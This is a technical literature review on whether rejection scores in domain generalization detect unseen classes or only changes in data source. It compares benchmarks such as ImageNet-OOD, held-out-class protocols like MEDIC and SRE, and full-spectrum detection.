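The closed-set part of the study covers 32 target domains and more than 2,500 combinations. The open-world part is much narrower, with 16 test domains that share about nine pools of images from 19 unseen classes. Müller and colleagues used a single threshold and plotted most of the results without giving exact values. The ranking of feature-based over logit-based scores could well change if the unseen classes were more similar to the known ones. In tests by Mondal and colleagues, for instance, maximum softmax and energy separated difficult unseen classes from ordinary ImageNet images better than Deep-KNN and ViM did.

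In the closing chapter of his thesis, Müller warns more generally that successes in domain generalization call for care, because researchers usually test a method on just a few domains. In ordinary machine learning, every test image provides some evidence about a classifier. In domain generalization, the question is how the classifier will do in the next new domain, so the unit of evidence is closer to a whole domain, and each domain gives only a single noisy signal. By that standard, the thousands of camera-trap images in TerraIncognita provide four observations, one for each of its domains.

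No independent repetition of the experiment has been found. A search up to October 2026 for the study's title and the name of its code found only one later work that contains the four extensions, Müller's own thesis, which reprints the experiment without adding a new one. The search didn't cover papers that cite the study, so it could have missed a repetition published under another name.

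## Do the scores detect the new class or the new data source?

In the extended TerraIncognita test, a rejection score that flags the PACS photos among the camera-trap images may not have detected the unfamiliar animals at all. It may be reacting to sharp focus, a centred subject, a different background, or the way someone resized and compressed the file. These properties depend on the data source, meaning the collection an image comes from. (A data source is not the same as a source domain, which is a domain used for training.)

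In all four extensions, the class and the data source change together, because Müller and colleagues took only images of unseen classes from the donor datasets. The change of source is milder in PACS than in TerraIncognita because the styles match, but PACS's sketches and DomainNet's may still differ in line width, detail or image size. How much this matters depends on whether networks detect such differences and, if they do, whether the differences affect the rejection scores.

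### Networks can tell data sets apart

In their 2011 "Name That Dataset" experiment, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to tell which of 12 widely used data sets an image came from, and it did much better than chance. The classifier used only simple hand-designed measurements, such as the directions of edges (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026, *What Are We Really Measuring?*). Torralba and Efros attributed its success to the collectors' choices of scenes, photographic style and framing.

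Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with collections that should be much harder to tell apart. YFCC consists of photos from Flickr, while CC and DataComp both contain captioned images from across the web. Liu and He trained a network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network classified 84.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Even a network with 7,000 parameters, compared with 25 million in a ResNet-50, reached 72.4%.

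Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible sets of three drawn from the six collections. The lowest accuracy, 62.8%, was for CC, DataComp and LAION. DataComp and LAION both draw on Common Crawl's web crawls, so a shared origin seems to make collections harder to separate.

Liu and He also divided images from YFCC at random into three groups and trained a network to tell the groups apart. The network could memorize small training sets, but on new images it did no better than chance. A network can therefore identify which collection a new image came from only when the collections differ systematically.

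Liu and He took a network that had learned its features from unlabelled ImageNet images, kept those features fixed, and trained only a final layer to predict which collection an image came from. It reached 76.2% accuracy on YFCC, CC and DataComp. This is the most relevant result for rejection scores because Deep-KNN and ViM use features, and these features contained information about the data source even though the network had not been trained to identify it. However, a trained layer can pick out a faint signal, whereas Deep-KNN reacts only to differences large enough to change the distances between images.

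### What gives the data source away?

A test designer can make a data source harder for networks to recognize if they rely mainly on traces of compression or resizing, but can do much less if they rely on the source's subjects and framing.

Liu and He tested whether the network relies only on low-level traces by damaging the training and test images in the same way. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.1% with heavy blur, to 75.1% with strong noise and to 78.4% when they shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels. They concluded that the network relies on more than these traces.

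Saleknia and Sabokrou disagree. They noticed that the collections differ in the original size of their images, and that resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on that size. They trained three networks to identify which collection an image came from, then tested them on 1,000 computer-generated textures with no recognizable content. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp when the textures measured 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and 49% to 57% to CC when the textures measured 640 × 640, a typical size in CC.

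In another test, they shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224, which blurs the traces of the original size. Accuracy dropped from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also resized each image down and back up, subtracted the result from the original, and trained networks on only the difference. These networks reached 88–89%, higher than networks trained on the images themselves.

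The shrinking test is not clear-cut, because shrinking removes detail in the picture itself as well as traces of resizing. Liu and He shrank their images further and still got 78.4% accuracy, although they used a hundred times as many training images. Traces of resizing probably explain much of the accuracy, but not all of it.

To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou took features from DINOv2, a network trained to give different crops of the same image similar features. They grouped these features into three clusters without using source labels. The clusters matched the three collections for only 47.0% of images, whereas a layer trained on the same features to predict the collection reached 66.9%. They take the 47.0% as evidence that the collections have similar content. It also suggests that a data source can be predicted from the features without being one of the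 main differences between images, so it may have little effect on a distance-based score. This may not hold for camera-trap frames and PACS photos, which differ visibly, because all three collections in the study are broad mixtures of web images.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether the features of 47 networks reveal how an image was processed. They varied the JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing of ImageNet photos, often too subtly for a person to notice. They then trained a linear layer to recover each setting from the features, without retraining the networks. Networks trained on images and text, such as CLIP, could exceed 80% accuracy for all three types of processing. Many ordinary ImageNet classifiers also did well.

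Ramos and colleagues then looked at nearest neighbours, which is closer to how Deep-KNN works. They measured how many of a photo's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (a smartphone or another camera). The share was 70.0% with one version of CLIP, but only 57.1% and 53.1% with two ImageNet classifiers. If the type of camera were the only difference, Deep-KNN with an ordinary classifier would probably react only slightly to it. The extensions also introduce differences in framing, background and lighting, which are likely to matter more.

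Saving all test images at the same size and compression can reduce the processing traces, though some from earlier processing may remain. No similar step will make an ordinary photo of a giraffe look like a camera-trap image.

### What happens when only the class changes?

The best evidence on whether rejection scores respond to these differences comes from ImageNet. ImageNet-1K is a selection from the much larger ImageNet-21K, and both went through the same collection process. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, used this to build a test in which the class changes but the data source hardly does. They started with the ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K and removed every class that might not be truly new:

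- Broader and narrower terms for known classes. "Frozen dessert" had to go because "ice cream" is a known class.
- All living things, because ImageNet's hierarchy treats them inconsistently. It doesn't list "cattle" under "herbivore", for example.
- Classes that fall under a general category the classifier may have learned instead. A classifier for dogs and vehicles may really separate animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat is new to it.
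- Classes that look the same in a picture, such as viola and violin.

The last step took 20 hours of manual work, followed by a six-hour check for mislabelled images. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Yang and colleagues tested nine rejection scores on 13 network architectures. Seven of the scores, including ViM and Deep-KNN, also appear in the study by Müller and colleagues. On ImageNet-OOD, the newer scores hardly improved on maximum softmax, the oldest and simplest of the nine. Their advantage on earlier benchmarks came from flagging fewer misclassified images of known classes, which helps under the class-based aim. They were no better at flagging images of unseen classes.

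Yang and colleagues also compared ImageNet-OOD, which contains new classes, with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in new styles. They grouped the images in both sets by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured with the features of a separate network. At similar distances, the newer scores flagged the known classes in new styles more readily than the new classes. In one example, they zoomed in on a photo of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier still recognized the ostrich, but the photo's rank relative to the ImageNet-OOD images worsened by 38.4% with ViM and by 39.6% with ReAct.

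They also ran the scores on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about any class. A useful detector of new classes should have no signal to use in such a network, but the scores still responded strongly to covariate shift.

These findings cast doubt on the open-world result of Müller and colleagues. ViM outperformed the logit-based scores when the unseen classes came from another data source, but its advantage over maximum softmax almost disappeared when the data source stayed the same. However, Yang and colleagues tested new-class detection without a new domain, used classifiers with 1,000 classes and excluded all living things, so their test is weak evidence about detecting an unfamiliar animal with a new camera. Their explanation for the earlier advantage also doesn't fit the TerraIncognita results, where ViM and Deep-KNN flagged more misclassified known-class images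 than maximum softmax did.

Some later benchmarks avoid the problem by holding out classes from the same data set. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) do this for ImageNet and camera-trap images in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*. They warn that using a separate data set for the unseen classes may introduce an unintended covariate shift.

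### Could the scores be measuring something else?

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the scores don't directly measure whether an image comes from a new class or a new data source. Feature-based scores measure whether an image has unusual features, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. A new class or a new data source can cause unusual features or uncertainty, but doesn't always do so.

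Their simplest example is a classifier trained to separate cars from trucks. Its training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a truck from a dog, so if a dog shares the features that set trucks apart from cars, the classifier may confidently call it a truck. Li and colleagues tested the idea with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. When they added dogs from the same data set, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped. All four classes came from the same data source, so the score could not detect the dogs through a difference in source.

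Scores based on uncertainty can also mistake known classes for new ones. Many ImageNet-1K photos show objects from several known classes, so a classifier's prediction should be uncertain. The logit-based scores barely separated these photos from the unseen classes of ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 60%.

Li and colleagues tested how well a network's features can separate known from unseen classes by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from examples of both. No deployed system could use the oracle, because it needs examples of the unseen classes in advance, but it estimates the best result any feature-based score could achieve. With the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than five percentage points below perfect.

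Most scores do worse than the oracle because they are computed without information about which differences matter. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the most useful feature directions for a given test, its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at flagging textures and nature photos. ViM did not consistently beat maximum softmax or Mahalanobis.

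A change of data source can therefore raise a score, just as a change of style can. The oracle learns to separate two data sets, much like the classifiers in "Name That Dataset", so on nature photos it could also succeed by recognizing the data source rather than the new class. ImageNet-OOD has fewer source differences for the oracle to use, so the ceiling measured there is a better indication of what class information the features contain.

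Li and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained only on known classes are the wrong tool for detecting unseen ones, but their experiments don't require so strong a conclusion. A score that measures something slightly different from whether a class is new can still be useful if the two usually agree, and in many tests the scores do much better than chance. The objection is also weaker under the error-based aim, because someone deciding whether to trust an answer has good reason to check the classifier's uncertainty, even if that uncertainty has nothing to do with a new class. The argument is strongest against treating a high rejection rate as proof that a score has detected something new.

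One obvious remedy is to train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images. In their experiments, this improved detection on most tests with unseen classes, but it lowered accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. For domain generalization, that loss would outweigh the gain in detection.

### A control with known classes from the donor

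A simple addition to the extended tests could show how much of the rejection comes from the data source. It is a proposal, and Müller and colleagues did not try it. Besides the unseen classes, the designer would also take images of known classes from the donor. For TerraIncognita, that means adding PACS photos of dogs, since "dog" is a known class in both data sets. The designer then applies the usual threshold and compares the rejection rates of three groups:

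- (a) known class, target domain: camera-trap frames of dogs
- (b) known class, donor: PACS photos of dogs
- (c) unseen class, donor: PACS photos of elephants

Groups (a) and (b) show the same class from different data sources, so b − a estimates the effect of the data source. Groups (b) and (c) come from the same data source but differ in class, so c − b estimates the effect of the class. The table shows invented results for two scores.

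| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Camera-trap dogs rejected | 30% | 30% |
| (b) PACS dogs rejected | 70% | 35% |
| (c) PACS elephants rejected | 75% | 75% |
| Effect of the data source, b − a | 40 points | 5 points |
| Effect of the class, c − b | 5 points | 40 points |

An extension without group (b) can't be used to distinguish these scores, because both reject 30% of images from the known class and 75% from the unseen one. For the first score, 40 points of this 45-point difference come from the data source, even though the whole difference looks like a response to new classes.

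The control needs no retraining, only extra images for the same classifier. The shared classes differ by benchmark:

- VLCS with PACS: dog and person.
- TerraIncognita with PACS: dog only.
- OfficeHome with DomainNet: at least alarm clock and backpack.
- PACS with DomainNet: probably several animals, including the dog, though the designer should check the names in both class lists.

A single shared class, as in TerraIncognita, is a weak basis for the comparison. If dogs are unusually easy or hard to classify, c − b will reflect that as well as the difference between known and unseen classes. The estimate is also imprecise. If PACS's images are spread evenly across its classes and domains, it has about 357 photos of dogs and 1,070 of the three unseen animals. The 95% margin of error on a difference between 70% and 75% would then be about ±5.4 points, so a class effect of 40 points would be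 obvious but one of 5 points could not be distinguished from zero.

The designer should also report how many images in group (b) the classifier labels correctly. If it mislabels most PACS photos of dogs, rejecting them is correct under the error-based aim, so a large effect of the data source may be partly desirable. If it labels them correctly, rejecting them discards correct answers because of where the photos came from.

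### What if the two effects don't add up?

Splitting the 45 points this way assumes that a new class raises the rejection rate by the same number of points whatever the data source, which may well be false. If a score already rejects 98% of PACS dogs, its rejection rate for elephants can be at most two points higher, however well it recognizes a new class.

The designer could avoid this ceiling by calculating the AUROC between groups (b) and (c), which needs no threshold and would be near 50% if the score couldn't separate known from unseen classes within the donor. The designer could also loosen the threshold until it accepts most donor images of known classes, then count how many elephants it still rejects.

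The assumption matters most for predicting how a system will treat an unfamiliar animal at the same camera. If the effects add, the first score should reject 30 + 5 = 35% of camera-trap frames showing an unseen animal.

Alternatively, a new class may reduce the score's acceptance rate by a fixed fraction. Among the donor images, the score accepts 30% of the dogs and 25% of the elephants, a reduction of one sixth. Reducing the 70% acceptance rate at the camera by a sixth gives about 58%, or a rejection rate of about 42%. The same three measurements therefore lead to different predictions, and only images of an unseen class from the target's own data source can show which is right. The original Terra Incognita set may have some, such as images of deer and foxes.

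### When are borrowed images a fair test?

New objects often arrive under new conditions. For example, someone might send a holiday photo of an elephant to a camera-trap classifier that has no elephant class. Any label it gave would be wrong, so the system should reject the photo. Under the error-based aim in particular, the rejection is correct even if it is based on the photo's sharp focus rather than the elephant. If most unseen classes will reach a deployed system this way, a test with borrowed images is realistic, and removing the difference in data source would make it less realistic.

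This defence depends on what else comes from the new data source. Similarly, Ramos and colleagues found that traces of image processing helped or harmed predictions depending on how closely they correlated with the class. Suppose the holiday photos include as many dogs as elephants, and the first score from the control rejects 70% of the dogs and 75% of the elephants. Of 1,000 photos, it rejects 350 dogs and 375 elephants. About 52% of the rejected photos show an unseen class, compared with 50% of all the photos, so a rejection is almost no evidence that the class is unseen.

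Rejecting the dogs also defeats the purpose of domain generalization. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) defines the detection task so that known classes with a changed appearance count as familiar and only new classes should be rejected. By that standard, reacting to the data source is a fault even if it leads to the right decision about an elephant.

A new class can also appear without a change in data source. A photo of a fox from a familiar camera has the same background, blur and resolution as that camera's photos of other animals. A score that relies mainly on the data source is unlikely to reject the fox, even if it rejected nearly every elephant in the test.

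## How do other protocols combine unseen classes with new domains?

The simplest way to get unseen classes from the target's own data source is to leave some of the benchmark's classes out of training. A researcher using PACS can delete every picture of a person from the source domains, train a classifier on the other six classes, and test it on all seven in the target domain. This setting is called open-set domain generalization. The cartoon people come from the same collection as the cartoon dogs, so a rejection score can't distinguish them by data source, although it could distinguish the borrowed elephants in the TerraIncognita extension that way.

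### Holding out classes of the same benchmark

Xiran Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Decision Boundaries*, put a benchmark's classes in alphabetical order and hold out the last ones. On PACS, the first six classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse and house) are known, and only "person" is unseen. On Digits-DG, which combines four collections of digit images, they use six known and four unseen classes, and on OfficeHome they vary the split. They choose between trained networks by closed-set accuracy on source-domain validation images, which include no unseen classes.

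"Person" is an awkward class to hold out, because people may still appear in the training pictures of horses and guitars. A test picture labelled "person" may also show a dog or a house. Xiran Wang and colleagues advise choosing data sets in which each image shows only its labelled class.

MEDIC, a method by Xiran Wang and colleagues, trains a detector for each known class alongside the ordinary classifier. If the classifier predicts "dog", the system rejects the image when the dog detector's score is below a threshold. The dog detector's positive examples are all dogs, while its negative examples come from five other classes. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the detector's boundary too tight around the training dogs, so it rejects dogs in a new style.

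To correct this, MEDIC changes the order in which the network learns:

1. Split the source domains into two groups and the known classes into two groups, which gives four batches. They might be photographed animals, photographed objects, sketched animals and sketched objects.
2. Take a trial training step on two batches that share neither a domain nor a class, such as photographed animals and sketched objects.
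3. Measure the loss on the other two batches after that step.
4. Return to the starting point and update the network using both pairs.

If A is the loss on the first pair, B the loss on the second, α the size of the trial step and β the weight of the second pair, this procedure approximately minimizes

A + βB − αβ(∇A · ∇B).

The last term favors gradients of the two losses that point in similar directions, so that a step that lowers the loss on one pair also lowers it on the other. Each product of gradients compares batches that differ in either domain or class, but not both.

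The extension MEDIC++, presented in *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), divides nine batches into three steps of three. It compares gradients between batches in different steps, which covers 27 of the 36 possible pairs. Using all nine batches in one step compares no pairs, and on PACS it lowered the area under the OSCR curve, which combines correct answers on known classes with rejection of unseen ones, from 85.2% to 81.7%. Using nine steps of one batch each compares all 36 pairs, but the score was lower still, at 77.3%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which rescales features within each batch and makes different classes look alike when each step contains only one batch.

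The table compares both versions with ordinary training (ERM). PACS and DomainNet use a ResNet-50, and accuracy covers the known classes only.

| Test (known : unseen) | Method | Accuracy | H-score | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (6:1) | ERM | 88.1% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| | MEDIC | 89.8% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| | MEDIC++ | 91.1% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| Digits-DG (6:4) | ERM | 81.3% | 60.2% | 66.0% |
| | MEDIC | 83.3% | 66.3% | 71.2% |
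| | MEDIC++ | 84.1% | 67.6% | 73.8% |
| DomainNet (100:245) | ERM | 54.7% | – | 46.2% |
| | MEDIC | 55.8% | – | 47.7% |
| | MEDIC++ | 56.1% | – | 48.1% |

OSCR can't exceed accuracy, so the gap between them reflects how often the system ranks unseen classes above correctly classified images. On DomainNet this gap only shrinks from 8.5 points with ERM to 8.1 with MEDIC++, so most of the small OSCR gain comes from better classification. On PACS the gap shrinks from 8.2 to 5.9 points and on Digits-DG from 15.3 to 10.3, so MEDIC++ also improves the ranking there.

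The detectors account for part of the improvement. On PACS, adding them to ERM raised the H-score from 77.2% to 79.9%. MEDIC's training procedure without the detectors reached 80.1%, and the two together reached 83.0%.

ERM's results for each PACS domain show how much a new style can affect the detection of an unseen class:

| Target domain | Accuracy | OSCR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 97.1% | 96.7% | 0.4 points |
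| Art painting | 90.0% | 82.4% | 7.6 points |
| Cartoon | 85.1% | 70.6% | 14.5 points |
| Sketch | 80.3% | 70.2% | 10.2 points |

The unseen class is "person" in every row, and each row's known and unseen images come from the same benchmark domain. The classifier separates people from the known classes almost perfectly in photos and much less well in cartoons. Photos may be unusually easy because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet photos. With only one unseen class, we also can't tell whether other classes would follow the same pattern.

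High closed-set accuracy doesn't guarantee good decisions about what to reject. On PACS, SWAD, a method that averages network weights during training, beat ERM in both accuracy (89.4%) and OSCR (82.2%), but its H-score was lower (71.6% against 77.2%). OSCR is computed over all thresholds and the H-score at only one, so SWAD probably ranked the images better but had a poor threshold. Xiran Wang and colleagues also found that the best threshold on source domains could work poorly on the target, notably for photos and sketches. Müller and colleagues had a similar problem with their 95% rule.

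### Held-out animals at a new camera

TerraIncognita gains the most from this approach because the borrowed images fit it worst. In *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble*, Ziyi Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) train on eight of its ten classes and hold out two. If they followed the alphabetical rule, the unseen classes are raccoon and squirrel. The same cameras photographed both the seen and unseen classes.

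Ziyi Wang and colleagues' method, SRE, starts from CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". SRE alters copies of the training images by changing their colours, blurring them or turning them grey. It then adjusts the network's attention to focus on the same regions in the original and the copy, and averages the versions of the adjustment that do this most consistently. Wang and colleagues reject unseen classes by applying a threshold to the predicted probabilities of every method they compare.

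| Test (known : unseen) | Method | Accuracy | H-score | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome (50:15) | CLIP without fine-tuning | 83.7% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| | MaPLe, an earlier fine-tuning method | 85.6% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| | SRE | 87.3% | 77.4% | 79.8% |
| TerraIncognita (8:2) | CLIP without fine-tuning | 34.3% | 34.3% | 25.1% |
| | MaPLe | 59.1% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| | SRE | 64.1% | 59.7% | 54.3% |

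On OfficeHome, SRE beats plain CLIP by 3.6 points in accuracy and 3.0 in OSCR, so there is no sign that it ranks unseen classes any better. On TerraIncognita, it beats MaPLe by 5.0 points in accuracy and 9.3 in OSCR, which suggests that it ranks them better than MaPLe does. Camera location 46 was the hardest for SRE, with an OSCR of 45.2%. Deep-KNN had also rejected most images from that location.

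These studies compare ways of training a classifier, and they decide which inputs to reject mainly from its output probabilities. They don't show whether ViM and Deep-KNN would still outperform the logit-based scores if the unseen animals came from the same cameras as the known ones. The held-out split would be a good way to test this.

### When the source domains have different classes

In all the tests so far, every source domain contains every known class. Shu, Cao and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *Open Domain Generalization with Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning*. In their setting, open domain generalization, one source might have photos of dogs and guitars, another paintings of guitars and horses, and a third sketches of houses. A class is known if it appears in at least one source. For each target image, the system has to name one of the known classes or answer "unknown".

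This makes it harder to separate class from style. If every training picture of a house is a sketch, a network can learn that pencil lines mean "house" and may then label a sketch of an unseen class as a house.

To fill such gaps, Shu and colleagues train one network per source domain and let the networks learn from each other's data. Their method, DAML, blends the features and labels of images from several domains:

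z = Σₖ λₖzₖ, y = Σₖ λₖyₖ.

Here zₖ and yₖ are the features and label of an image from domain k, and the random weights λₖ add up to 1. With three source domains, a typical setting gives the network's own domain an average weight of 60% and the other two 20% each. A network trained mainly on sketches therefore also learns something about dogs from the photos. Each network also learns from the other networks' predictions on its images. At test time, DAML averages all the networks' predictions.

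Shu and colleagues avoided methods that make features similar across domains, because they expected such methods to match the wrong classes when the domains' class sets differ. Noguchi and Shirakawa (2023) tested two of these methods in *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization*. CORAL penalizes differences between source domains in how features vary together, and MMD penalizes differences between their whole feature distributions. The table gives accuracy on known classes followed by the H-score, both averaged over four target domains and three training runs.

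| Method | Open-domain PACS | Open-domain OfficeHome | Multi-Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.7% / 45.6% | 53.2% / 50.1% | 45.1% / 47.0% |
| CORAL | 58.2% / 52.8% | 57.3% / 53.3% | 46.6% / 48.4% |
| MMD | 57.7% / 51.8% | 56.9% / 52.8% | 46.5% / 48.2% |
| DAML | 67.5% / 55.5% | 56.7% / 53.7% | 46.4% / 48.2% |
| CORAL with several networks and blended features | 68.3% / 53.9% | 57.4% / 54.0% | 46.6% / 49.4% |

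On two of the three data sets, CORAL and MMD did about as well as DAML. On PACS, DAML was clearly more accurate, but its lead over CORAL in H-score is uncertain because its score varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 4.3 points). Adding an ensemble and the blended features to CORAL closed the gap in accuracy, and each training epoch took 17 seconds, compared with 33 for DAML. The mismatch that worried Shu and colleagues evidently did less harm than expected.

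On OfficeHome, the gains of DAML, CORAL and MMD came from classes that appear in one or two source domains. On classes in all three, these methods did slightly worse than ERM. Open-domain PACS has no class in all three sources, which may help explain why ERM did so badly there. In Xiran Wang and colleagues' tests on PACS, where all the sources share the known classes, ERM with the same type of network, a ResNet-18, reached 82.1% accuracy, 32 points higher than on open-domain PACS. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the missing classes may not account for the whole difference.

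Multi-Datasets takes its training images from three collections (Office-31, STL-10 and the computer-generated part of VisDA2017) and its test images, of both known and unseen classes, from DomainNet. Because every test image comes from an unfamiliar source, detecting that unfamiliarity doesn't help a classifier find the unseen classes. The control proposed for the open-world extensions makes a similar comparison, between PACS dogs and PACS elephants.

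### What holding out classes gains and costs

Holding out classes from the same benchmark largely removes the advantage a rejection score could get from differences between data sources. Small differences may remain, because PACS draws on several collections and may take its images of people from them in different proportions than its images of dogs.

A second advantage is that every source domain also has images of the held-out classes, which the researcher removed from training but can still use for testing. If people are the held-out class in PACS and cartoons are the target domain, the researcher can test the classifier on photos of people as well as on cartoons of them. The first test changes only the class, while the second changes both class and domain. Müller and colleagues added borrowed images only to the target domain, so their extensions don't allow this comparison.

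The main drawback of holding out classes is that most classifiers must be retrained, because one trained on all seven PACS classes has no unseen class left in PACS. An open-world extension works with any finished PACS classifier. Plain CLIP doesn't need retraining under either approach, since removing a class only means removing its name from the list of possible answers. Training on fewer classes also makes the task easier, so closed-set results can't be compared with published results for the full benchmark. MEDIC's accuracy on PACS was 88.3% with seven known classes and 89.8% with six, and SRE's on TerraIncognita was 60.8% with ten and 64.1% with eight.

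The results also depend on which classes the researcher holds out and how many. In the OfficeHome tests with MEDIC++, that method did best at most ratios of known to unknown classes, but a variant of another method did better with 30 known classes. Splitting the classes alphabetically stops researchers from choosing a split that favours their own method, though it doesn't make the split representative.

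Small benchmarks make this problem worse. Holding out one PACS class tests the system on only one new concept, and holding out more leaves fewer known classes to train on. VLCS has only five classes. One solution is to hold out each class in turn. For PACS, this requires training 28 networks per method, one for each combination of seven classes and four target domains, compared with four for the alphabetical split. VLCS requires 20. This is feasible for networks of this size, and the spread of the results would show how much the choice of class matters.

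Some benchmarks may avoid this trade-off. DomainBed dropped some animals from the original Terra Incognita set, and these could serve as unseen classes for an existing ten-class classifier without retraining, if the cameras at the chosen locations recorded enough of them.

### Training for both tasks at once

Some methods train a classifier to handle both new domains and unseen classes. They work under different conditions from post-hoc scores, and their results depend on which data they are allowed to use.

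*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) introduces SCONE, a method that learns from unlabelled "wild" images collected where the system will operate. They include ordinary images, known classes with a changed appearance, and unseen classes. SCONE uses them to train a detector for unseen classes and to make the classifier more robust. It also keeps a margin between the detector's boundary and the ordinary images, which leaves room for known classes that look somewhat different.

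Wild images are easy to collect, and assuming they are available is reasonable for a camera trap that has been running for months. But SCONE trains on images from the target domain, so its problem is closer to unsupervised domain adaptation than to domain generalization. Comparing it directly with ViM or Deep-KNN would be unfair, because its training images include examples of what it must accept and reject.

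CRoFT, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduce in *CRoFT*, needs only labelled source images. It leaves CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged and adds a small trainable layer after each. Its training goal has two unusual parts:

- For each training image, it computes the energy from the similarity between the image and each class name. It then makes the gradient of the energy with respect to the new layers as small as possible.
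- It generates artificial image features that differ from the originals as much as possible but still lead to the right class, and trains on those too. They stand in for known classes in a difficult new domain.

The first part is based on the reasoning that known classes should have low energy, and the gradient is zero where the energy reaches a minimum. But a gradient can also be zero at a maximum or on a flat stretch, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee low energy. Zhu and colleagues also justify the first part by showing that, under their assumptions, small energy gradients make the curvature of the classification loss similar across domains, which earlier work had linked to better performance in new domains. They report improvements of up to 20% in detecting unseen classes.

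Zhu and colleagues define classifying known classes in a new domain and detecting unseen classes as separate tasks. A classifier can do well on both and still be unusable. Suppose it labels 90% of cartoon dogs correctly when it has to choose a known class, and its rejection score separates photos of dogs from photos of pandas with an AUROC of 95%. It could still reject every cartoon dog, and neither test would show this, because the first doesn't allow rejection and the second contains no cartoons.

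### Full-spectrum detection

Full-spectrum detection closes this gap by requiring the system to accept images of known classes whose appearance has changed. It therefore penalizes a score that rejects cartoon dogs, even if that score rejects pandas very well.

If w is the share of changed images among the known ones, the full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = (1 − w) × AUROC against ordinary images + w × AUROC against changed images.

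Ordinary detection tests correspond to w = 0. Domain generalization corresponds to w = 1, because every known image in the target domain has a changed appearance.

Mondal and colleagues' ImageNet results give a rough idea of how much this matters. The researchers measured how well each score separates ordinary images from difficult unseen classes, and from known classes in new styles. If the scores of all three groups followed bell curves of equal width, those two figures would also determine the AUROC between the unseen classes and the new styles. The last two columns are estimates based on this assumption.

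| Score | Unseen classes against ordinary images | Unseen classes against new styles | Full-spectrum AUROC at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76% | 44% | 60% |
| Energy | 76% | 34% | 55% |
| ViM | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| Deep-KNN | 71% | 27% | 49% |

By this estimate, all four scores would, more often than not, rate a painting of a known class as more likely to be unseen than a photo of a difficult unseen class. ViM and Deep-KNN would do no better than guessing in the full-spectrum test. The real distributions surely differ from bell curves, and easier unseen classes would give higher figures. Still, the two scores that did best in the open-world extensions could drop the most when a test penalizes sensitivity to style.

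This comparison is harsh in one respect, because the known classes appear as paintings and cartoons and the unseen ones as ordinary photos. The score has to be unaffected by a large change in style but still distinguish a new class that appears without one. ImageNet-FS-X, a full-spectrum benchmark by Noda and colleagues (2025), matches the covariate shift of the known and unseen classes, so style doesn't indicate whether a class is known. The PACS extension matches donor and target styles for the same reason, but ImageNet-FS-X takes both groups of classes from ImageNet.

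Full-spectrum detection follows the class-based aim, so a system scores higher for accepting known-class images even when the classifier misclassifies them. Reporting the classifier's accuracy on accepted images alongside the AUROC would show these errors.

In the table comparing the protocols, "Mostly" means that images of known and unseen classes come from the same data set, though small differences may remain between the collections it was built from.

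| Protocol | Origin of unseen classes | Is retraining needed? | Is class separated from data source? | Number of unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world extension | another data set | no | no | PACS 10, OfficeHome 5, VLCS 3, TerraIncognita 3 |
| Held-out classes, as in MEDIC and MEDIC++ | same benchmark | yes | mostly | PACS 1, Digits-DG 4, DomainNet 245 |
| Held-out classes, as in SRE | same benchmark | yes, except for plain CLIP | mostly | OfficeHome 15, TerraIncognita 2 |
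| Open domain generalization | same data set as the target's known classes | yes | mostly | varies with the class sets |
| Full-spectrum detection | same or another data set | only if known classes are held out | only if both groups share a source and a style | varies with the benchmark |

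## Is a class still unseen if the model met it in pretraining?

PACS and VLCS are too small to train a modern image classifier from scratch, so researchers start with a network pretrained on a much larger collection of images and fine-tune it on the source domains. A PACS classifier has no label for "backpack", but it may have learned to recognize backpacks during pretraining.

"Unseen" can therefore mean three different things:

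- The class is absent from the task's labels, so the classifier can't name it.
- The class is absent from the images used for fine-tuning.
- The class is absent from everything the network ever trained on, including the pretraining data.

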